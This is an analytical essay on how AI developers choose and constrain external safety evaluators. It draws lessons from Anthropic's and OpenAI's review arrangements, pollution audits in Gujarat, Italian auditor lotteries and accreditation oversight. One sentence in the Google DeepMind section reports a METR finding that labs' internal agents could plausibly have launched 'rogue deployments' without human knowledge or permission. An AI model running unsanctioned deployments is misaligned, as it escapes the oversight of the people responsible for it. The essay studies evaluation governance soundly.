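1. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve it.
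2. They send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. An external reviewer receives it within a week of that, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons.
3. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how to reduce the risks.
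4. The reviewer also judges the redactions in the public version, including whether they hide anything that matters to its disagreements.

Anthropic requires a reviewer to have experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, an understanding of how such tests can mislead, and incentives to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be related to, romantically involved with or living with an Anthropic employee. Anthropic consults its board on the choice and needs approval from the Trust, which gained this power in April.

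Anthropic's rules for its external reviewer are better than those the Illinois law sets for auditors. Someone other than management must approve the choice of reviewer, and the reviewer sees nearly everything. It can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it during the review, so a developer that pressured its reviewer would risk having that made public.

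But Anthropic promises a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with it. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. The early warning threshold in METR's review seems to be this doubling. If so, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already met the first condition, although Anthropic had concluded otherwise. METR reviewed that part of the report anyway, but the policy might not have required a review. The Trust can also demand a review on its own initiative.

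The reviewer starts work only after management has approved the report, and Anthropic says only that it will try to start the review earlier. The section on external review has no rule on who pays the reviewer, when Anthropic may replace it or what must happen if the reviewer disagrees. Since July, Anthropic has been allowed to split a report among reviewers, as long as at least one sees each part. This brings in more expertise, but it may mean that no outsider reads the whole argument.

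All of this is voluntary. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July, and the July revision redefined the doubling threshold so that it no longer counts as crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which is a sensible reason, but the company being reviewed still controls the definition that makes a review compulsory.

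### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI has published more about its contracts with assessors than about how it chooses them. The contract excerpts in its November 2025 post allowed assessors to publish only non-commercial research, and only after OpenAI had approved it in writing. Confidential information included the output of unreleased models, anything the assessor discovered by using them, and the terms of the contract itself. Read literally, these terms would prevent an assessor that found a serious problem before release from disclosing either the problem or the restriction without permission. OpenAI said it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The quoted clauses don't limit its review to those grounds or set a deadline for it, though other parts of the contracts may. One excerpt lifts most of the secrecy after two years.

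The terms have since improved. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has a similar right, and can also take disputes to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation and will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI's committee becomes involved after a dispute arises or the report is finished, whereas in the Anthropic procedure a separate body approves the reviewer at the start.

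OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to one of the principles it issued in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that the company's safety argument is weak. Nobody can exploit that finding, and a long delay could leave customers relying on the argument.

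OpenAI's advice on methods is more useful against lenient testing. OpenAI recommends that assessments disclose which system the evaluator tested, with what tools and resources, how hard the evaluator tried to draw out its abilities, and how the evaluator checked the results. With these details, another expert could sometimes tell whether a favorable result came from a safe model or a lenient test.

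Google DeepMind has been less open. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged it to be more transparent about third-party tests for dangerous capabilities and to invest more in them. Google later took part, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Google has therefore admitted a serious evaluator, but we can't infer from this how it would choose a reviewer for its own safety claims.

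### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments of AI still relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers offered more access, they used individual contracts that the public rarely saw, and they had much influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers often couldn't tell how an evaluator had run a test, or whether anyone had softened or withheld a bad result. In other industries, by contrast, companies routinely show confidential records to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers under strict rules.

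Their remedy includes standard contract terms to prevent auditor shopping, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, because an AI system can change within days. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

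At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of existing practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the organisation. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and need new technical methods.

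METR's work at Anthropic seems to have partly met AAL-2 on one question, the speed of AI research. METR didn't examine the whole company. The cancelled check on computing power would have made it rely less on what Anthropic said.

Published levels would make it harder to pass off a light audit as a thorough one, because customers could compare an AAL-1 developer with an AAL-2 rival. A developer could still pick the more lenient of two AAL-2 auditors. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practice first-hand and whose organisations would probably get more work if lawmakers took the paper's advice.

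### Where capture could begin

Transluce's pilot shows how voluntary access can put pressure on an unpaid evaluator. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its verdict on the pilot while negotiating for access it badly wants. It has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. That is a good defence against quiet pressure, though it can't show which requests Transluce decided not to make.

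The small number of developers makes the pressure worse. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into reports on the industry. Only four companies took part in the first such report of 2026. If one of them withdrew, METR would lose no fee, but its reports would leave out a large part of the industry. Anthropic recognises the problem in its policy, which cites a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies as an example of an unsuitable reviewer. A strict reading of this example might exclude most specialists, while a loose one would admit a firm that earned 90% of its income from developers.

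Evaluators can also take jobs with the developers they assess, and developers can buy whole evaluation organisations. Anthropic's policy forbids conflicts of interest in general, but it names only financial interests and close relationships as examples, not past or prospective jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for the company's embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the owners of any assessor that might attract such an offer have far more at stake than an audit fee. Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement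 looks a lot like contract work.

Confidentiality can distort a report even when the evaluator is honest. Some redactions in METR's report on Anthropic were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does not let it publish a claim based only on an employee's statement. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can look for records that prove it or ask OpenAI for formal confirmation. If it finds no records and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may exist only in employees' memories.

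The case for placing evaluators inside developers is still strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use internally long before release. Anthropic has pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier labs.

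OpenAI's pilot falls well short of that. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

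Evaluators with deeper access may spend months among a developer's staff and come to share their view of which risks are reasonable, much as colleges and their accreditors can come to think alike. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who comes in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is fair because these people will see the company's secrets, but a company could use the same power to keep out a known critic.

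### The October dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said its work required a high degree of trust. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

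Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three fired employees wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them for work with other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

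Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can have a duty to talk to an evaluator and still break a rule about what to share. An outsider would need to compare the messages with OpenAI's policy and its agreement with METR to decide whether the three broke a rule. Deciding whether that was the real reason would also require knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches.

The three also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right, this matters to evaluators because employees tell them about problems they wouldn't have known to look for. Under the November terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees who remember what happened in October may therefore choose not to speak to Apollo.

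### Shopping, or only the opportunity

Developers have ample opportunity to shop for favorable evaluators because they choose who evaluates them, set the scope and can decline to invite an evaluator back. None of the policies, contracts and reports discussed above records a developer dropping an evaluator over an adverse finding. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 could have kept both the finding and the reason for dropping the evaluator secret.

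Some evidence suggests that AI developers are willing to work with evaluators who may criticise them. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and after the dispute over Korbak. Anthropic gave METR the private document that METR then used to question the public one. Mowshowitz criticises the terms of OpenAI's pilot but considers all four assessors good choices. OpenAI would probably have chosen other assessors if it wanted only praise.

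The removal of the computing check at Anthropic is documented only as a cut in scope. Without Anthropic's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it feared the result, worried about secrecy or thought the work would take too long.

The most useful records for settling such cases would be the original scope of each assessment with every later change, the date the developer first heard of an adverse finding, and the date and stated reason for ending the relationship. A developer that dismissed an evaluator a week after seeing a damaging draft would have more to explain than one that did so before testing began. Comparing the evaluators named in successive safety reports is less reliable, because a missing evaluator may just have been busy. METR tentatively plans another industry-wide assessment for late 2026, so outsiders may soon see whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all agree to take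 part again.

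## Random assignment, separate payment and mandatory rotation

AI developers choose their own evaluators today and would still do so under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. The most direct remedy for auditor shopping is to have someone else choose. Governments have seldom tried this, but studies of pollution auditors in India and municipal auditors in Italy suggest that it can work. Rules that limit how long a client may keep the same auditor are more common, but the evidence for them is weaker.

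### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, which reported to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the regulator's help. The sample was the 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the new scheme and left 240 under the old one.

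The new scheme had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Plants under the old scheme reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would have cost for most of them.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places and arrived without warning.
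4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were still audited under the old scheme, without warning the auditors. These auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, for 73% of plants, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

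Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old scheme falsely showed that a plant complied. The new scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new scheme, where auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

Several audit firms worked under both schemes at once. They reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the new scheme.

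About six months after the last audit, plants in the new scheme were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. J-PAL is a research centre that promotes randomised experiments, and Duflo and colleagues belong to it. This effect is less certain in size than the effect on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old scheme heavily influence the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11.

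Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was only slightly too high. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour where a bad report had consequences. They may do less under the FRONTIER Act, because an adverse assessment would bring no penalty in itself.

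By a rough calculation, the new scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which part did the work?

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fund, the re-checks or the accuracy pay. The sample was too small to test each part on its own, and Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor that nobody re-checks can keep a higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still report falsely. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone re-checks a fifth of the work. An assigned auditor will still invent readings if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking them.

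The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new scheme, which provides some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the new scheme had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but it started for everyone in the new scheme at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors in the new scheme were also reporting more pollution than the others from the start, before accuracy affected their pay.

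A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Italian municipalities must have their budgets audited, and until 2012 the mayor's majority on the council chose the auditors for a three-year term, renewable once. A law of August 2011 replaced this choice with a random draw from a public list. It took effect in each municipality when the sitting auditor's term ended, which for most was between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used these differences in timing to compare 5,603 municipalities before and after the change. The auditors' duties and the national rules on their pay stayed the same.

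Municipalities with a randomly drawn auditor improved their net budget surplus by 8% and repaid 9% more debt. They raised over 20% more from property tax, mainly by taxing previously untaxed property. The draw also reduced personal ties. After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to below 1%, and the share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to about 1%.

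However, besides changing who chose auditors, the reform brought in many new ones and practically ended reappointment, which 57% of auditors had previously received. Vannutelli found that the reform had less effect where the last auditor to be chosen rather than assigned had been serving a second and final term. Those auditors could not be reappointed, so they may already have been stricter. The study also measures the health of municipal budgets, not the accuracy of audit reports, and a mayor might improve a budget for reasons the auditor never wrote down. Even so, it shows that assignment can be effective without a central fund or a bonus for accuracy.

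### From experiment to rule

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait for the High Court, so they began only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and neither the plants nor the officials can influence the draw. Plants pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that the on-site re-checks had still not started four years later. Officials were reading the audit reports instead. They gave 3ie no reason for the delay, but 3ie suggests that the cause may be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors.

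Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives figures on how accurate the audits have been since 2015, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. The missing re-checks would have been the best way to find out. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the improvement might fade, for example if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but didn't adopt it. The national government has since required random assignment of auditors to projects, in the Environment Audit Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025). The rules leave fees to later guidelines, though, and elsewhere they list audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company running the project, among an auditor's tasks. This contradicts the rule on random assignment if it covers required audits, but is harmless if it covers only extra,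 voluntary ones.

### Drawing lots for AI evaluators

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework for governments that warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for the least demanding evaluator (Anthropic, 2026). It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. This suggestion is significant because Anthropic would lose its own choice of evaluator. But the framework says only that agencies "could" do these things. It more firmly recommends that the law require developers to engage at least one qualified, independent evaluator, which would still let developers choose their evaluator.

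Rating evaluators is harder than rating pollution auditors because usually nobody knows the correct answer. If an agency rated evaluators on their published reasoning, the ratings would also depend on what the developer had allowed them to publish. Redactions removed much of the best evidence from METR's report on Anthropic, and the report might have scored badly for that reason alone, so the agency would need to read the full version.

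The shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle. Italy draws three names for each vacancy from more than 150,000 accountants who can serve as municipal auditors, so it matters little that about a fifth of those drawn first say no. An AI regulator might have only half a dozen auditors to draw from, some with quite different skills. If the draw sent specialists in deceptive behaviour to assess the risk of biological weapons, their report would be independent but poor. The regulator could keep a separate list for each kind of danger, but some lists might then have only one auditor.

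In a newer summary of the Italian study, Vannutelli reports that the gains from random assignment were larger where auditors had more expertise. Independence and knowledge both matter, and assessors sometimes gain that knowledge through ties to the client. Excluding every expert who owns shares in AI companies, for example, could leave too few qualified auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only the lead auditor from holding shares directly in the client and have the others disclose what they own.

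*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* likewise treats financial conflicts as something that disclosure and recusal can manage.

 

Recusal rules could also let a developer manipulate a random draw by offering a paid contract to an evaluator it fears. If the evaluator accepted, the conflict of interest would remove it from the next draw.

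A newly assigned evaluator also has to learn how the developer works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this as a drawback of rotation, and it applies equally to random assignment. If learning the systems takes three months, an evaluator spends a quarter of a one-year term on it, but 5% of a five-year term. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for clients that are hard to get to know.

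Security screening could let developers choose their evaluator despite the random draw. Developers will want to vet anyone who gets deep access, and some tests, such as those involving nuclear weapons, may need government security clearance. But a developer that may reject three of the four evaluators on a list can pick the one it wants. The regulator could avoid this by clearing every evaluator before the draw, using the same standard for all developers. That would take time and shrink the list further.

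Assignment also doesn't make a developer cooperate. A developer could admit its assigned evaluator and then show it very little. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly proposes letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a finding, so that a developer can't pass by withholding information. Similarly, one enforcement option in Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if the evaluator had too little time or access.

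### A common fund

Separate payment is easier to arrange than assignment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. At the time, this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would select and pay the assessors. Even the smallest contribution would cover several audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate.

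Paying assessors from a fund keeps them from losing income when they displease one developer, but developers would still want mild assessments and might jointly press the fund for them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, provide the initial money. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could also stop paying after a bad report. With five equal contributors, one withdrawal would cost the fund a fifth of its income, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

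Having the fund choose assessors may matter more than having it pay them. New York's car inspection stations were lenient even though the price of an inspection was fixed. Italy's municipal auditors had a bigger effect once mayors could no longer choose them, although the rules on pay hadn't changed. No study has directly compared independent selection with independent payment, but these cases suggest that a fund would achieve little if developers still picked their assessors. Guaranteed access would probably help evaluators such as METR and Transluce more than a new source of fees.

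### Putting an insurer's money at risk

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance, which would leave the choice with developers but make an insurer do the checking. LawAI adds that an insurer may invest in safety when its clients would not. A homeowner has little reason to care whether a fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but a company that insures most of the street benefits from that protection. An insurer of several AI developers could likewise gain from research into safeguards that all of them could use.

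Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory disaster insurance programme for developers whose models exceed a threshold of effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for how efficiently it is used. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute because it is easier to measure than danger. If the fee depended on nothing else, however, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one whose model used the same effective compute.

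Insurers would have to see the risk to price it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers currently can't tell which AI models their business clients use, or whether those clients have the safety controls they describe. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers make their clients safer. An insurer of frontier developers would need much the same access and expertise as an evaluator.

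Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. If no insurer would cover a frontier developer, an insurance mandate would either stop its work or force the government to provide the cover, putting public money at risk.

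An insurer that wants the business must compete for clients, as an auditor does. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $600 million of insured damage. The expected loss is $12 million a year, so a careful insurer would charge more than that. A rival makes a quick inspection and offers the same cover for $10 million. It will lose money in the long run, but it has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left by the time the loss arrives. The insurer's capital therefore deters leniency only if the people who set its prices share in its losses.

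### Limits on how long an auditor may stay

Most rules on rotation come from company auditing. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal, requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken in favour of rotating firms too, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress left this out. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board took up the idea in 2011 and met strong opposition from companies and audit firms. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a rule, and the Board soon dropped the idea.

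Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firm after ten years, though they still choose the new firm. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it uses two firms jointly.

Changing the partner removes someone who may have grown too close to the client, but the firm still has the same income to protect. The factory audits give some support to changing people, since returning teams reported fewer violations. In Spain, changes of partner within a firm also seem to have given companies little opportunity to shop. Rotating firms limits how long both the income and the relationship last, but the client must then go back to the market for a new auditor.

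Gujarat and Italy both limited auditors' tenure before their reforms. A Gujarati audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an Italian municipal auditor could serve no more than two terms. The audits might have been even worse without these limits, but rotation was not enough in Gujarat, where plants chose each new auditor and 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance.

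### South Korea's mixture of choice and assignment

South Korea alternates between company-chosen and regulator-designated auditors under a law that followed a 2015 accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding. A listed company that has chosen its own auditors for six years must accept one designated by the Financial Services Commission for the next three, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*.

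Researchers disagree about the results. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation was associated with better financial reporting, measured mainly by earnings smoothing, the practice of evening out profits to make a company look steadier than it is. But *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, which covers listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average after designation and improved only where the same auditor had previously served for at least six years. This could be because a new auditor brings a fresh view but knows the company less well. The fresh view is worth most after a long relationship, while after a shorter one the lost knowledge may matter more.

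Quality also fell once the designated period ended, according to *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과*. Companies could then choose their own auditors again, so shopping is one possible explanation. But these companies did no worse than others that changed auditors for other reasons, which suggests that the change itself caused at least some of the decline. All three studies infer quality indirectly and did not re-check the audits.

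The cost is also hard to estimate. Average audit fees for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. Designation probably contributed, because a company can't bargain by threatening to leave an auditor that the regulator has chosen. But the government revised the whole audit law at the same time, so designation may not account for the entire increase. Some of the extra money may also have paid for more thorough work, as the higher fees in Gujarat did.

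The Commission now plans to let mid-sized accounting firms with high audit quality audit large listed companies, as Asia Business Daily's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality* reports. Like Anthropic's proposal, the plan makes assignment depend on quality, but it also gives the regulator more firms to choose from.

### Four providers and a five-year limit

Mandatory rotation ends long relationships between auditors and clients, but it also lets the client choose a new auditor at every change. A client looking for leniency doesn't stand out when everyone has to switch, whereas a sudden switch would be a warning sign for outsiders to investigate if auditors normally stayed. The client can also spend the final years of one contract getting to know the candidates for the next, who have a strong incentive to seem agreeable.

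Suppose four AI evaluators, A, B, C and D, are competent to assess a developer. A earns much of its income from other work for the developer, and B hopes the developer will acquire B. C and D have no such ties. No evaluator may serve more than five years in a row, but an evaluator can return after five years away. The developer prefers A and B.

| Rule | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
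| Free choice, no limit | A | A | A |
| Free choice, five-year limit | A | B | A |
| One random draw, no limit | A, B, C or D | The same one | The same one |
| New random draw every five years | A, B, C or D | One of the other three | Anyone but the last |
| Conflicts barred, five-year limit | C or D | The other one | The first one again |

If the developer can choose freely, rotation here only makes it alternate between two conflicted evaluators. A single random draw gives the developer a 50% chance of a conflicted evaluator for all 15 years. If the regulator draws again every five years, the chance is still 50% in each period, but the chance of a conflicted evaluator in all three is ½ × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 6%. A and B would also have to consider that an independent successor might discover what they had overlooked. Koivula and Tlaie propose such a combination, in which the fund selects assessors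 and those who work with a single company rotate after a set period.

Barring evaluators with conflicts of interest does more than any random draw, because only C and D remain and the developer can't pick a favourite after the first period. But if C serves first, the developer knows that D will follow and has five years to win D over. If D closes or accepts a contract from the developer, the regulator must let C stay past the rotation limit, admit an evaluator with a conflict, or leave the developer without an assessment.

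A five-year maximum term also doesn't stop the developer from dismissing an evaluator early. Suppose the regulator draws C from all four evaluators and the developer dismisses it after a year. The next draw is between A, B and D, so the developer has a two in three chance of getting A or B, which it prefers, and it can try again if it gets D. Random assignment therefore needs a fixed term that the client can't cut short. Italian councils can dismiss an auditor only if they prove a failure of duty, and a law on AI evaluators could let the regulator, not the developer, decide whether an evaluator had failed in its duty.

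## Reviewing assurance providers and judging them by outcomes

An assurance provider that a regulator picks by lot and protects from dismissal can still do poor work, so someone has to check the providers. A recognising body can review a provider's rules and records every few years, or it can look at what happened to the clients the provider approved. There is little evidence that periodic reviews improve results. Outcomes are more informative, but only if there are enough client failures to measure, and AI catastrophes will probably be far too rare for that.

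### Do recognition reviews help students?

Few researchers have tested whether federal oversight of accreditors makes colleges better. *Overseeing the Overseers*, a pilot study by the higher education research group Ithaka S+R, examined a 2008 law that changed what accreditors had to check. One accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, rewrote its standards in response, shortly before its own federal review in June 2012. The new standards applied to colleges that sought to renew their accreditation from January 2012 onward.

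Ithaka S+R compared 363 colleges, some of which began renewing their accreditation under new standards between 2012 and 2014 and the rest under the old standards in 2009 or 2010. Bachelor's degrees per 100 full-time-equivalent students rose by 0.87 in the first group and fell by 0.46 in the second, a difference of 1.33. Statistical controls reduced the difference to 1.03, which could easily have arisen by chance. The differences in associate degrees, student debt and loan repayment were also too small to distinguish from chance. The accreditor was about three percentage points more likely to refuse renewal under the new standards, but its total number of sanctions did not rise.

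This is only weak evidence against recognition reviews. The 2008 law was a poor test of tighter oversight because it also gave colleges more freedom to define success and barred the Secretary of Education from setting standards for student achievement. The data on student outcomes end in 2014, before most students who enrolled under the new standards could have finished a bachelor's degree.

The Government Accountability Office, cited by Ithaka S+R, found that between 2009 and 2014 accreditors were no more likely to act against colleges with poor student outcomes than against colleges with strong ones. The Department of Education recognised these accreditors throughout, so it either missed the pattern in its reviews or had no rule against it.

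### Good paperwork, missed faults

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, shows that an assurance provider's paperwork may reveal little about its verdicts. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. It can show that it meets them through a state inspection or a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). In the 2021 fiscal year, 82% of hospitals used an accreditor.

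For about a decade CMS scored accreditors on tasks such as sending complete letters, notifying facilities promptly and reporting inspections accurately. Average scores on the measures it used from 2017 to 2019 ranged from 85% to 99%, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). In 2020 CMS recognised that the measures were "administrative in nature" and did not assess how well accreditors judged compliance. In the 2019 fiscal year, state inspectors re-inspected 99 accredited hospitals and found that the accreditors had missed serious problems at 42.

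CMS still needs accurate records, at least to know which hospitals it can re-inspect, but good records are weak evidence that an accreditor finds dangerous faults. Proposals for overseeing AI evaluators could also rely too heavily on measures that don't show whether evaluators find such faults. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends competence assessments, continuing training, public registers, peer review, complaints procedures and published disciplinary outcomes. These would help to exclude incompetent or dishonest evaluators. Only the peer reviews and complaints seem likely to show that a particular verdict was wrong, and only if reviewers could see the evidence behind it.

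### Publishing student results by accreditor

In 2016, after Corinthian and ITT collapsed, the Department's advisory committee on accreditors introduced dashboards that compared accreditors on their colleges' graduation rates, student debt and loan defaults. It also began asking accreditors about these figures at public hearings.

Ithaka S+R followed 3,783 colleges from 2012 to 2019. The share of borrowers who defaulted within three years fell by about half a percentage point in 2016. Graduation rates at colleges offering courses shorter than four years jumped by 1.3 points, and their yearly trend then improved by 0.9 points. Graduation rates at four-year colleges did not clearly jump, but their yearly trend improved by 0.7 points.

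The dashboards may not have caused the improvements. The government had launched the College Scorecard, which publishes results for individual colleges, in 2015. Ithaka S+R also found improvements when it repeated the analysis with 2015 as the starting date. Every college experienced both changes at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Ithaka S+R warns against reading the result as causal.

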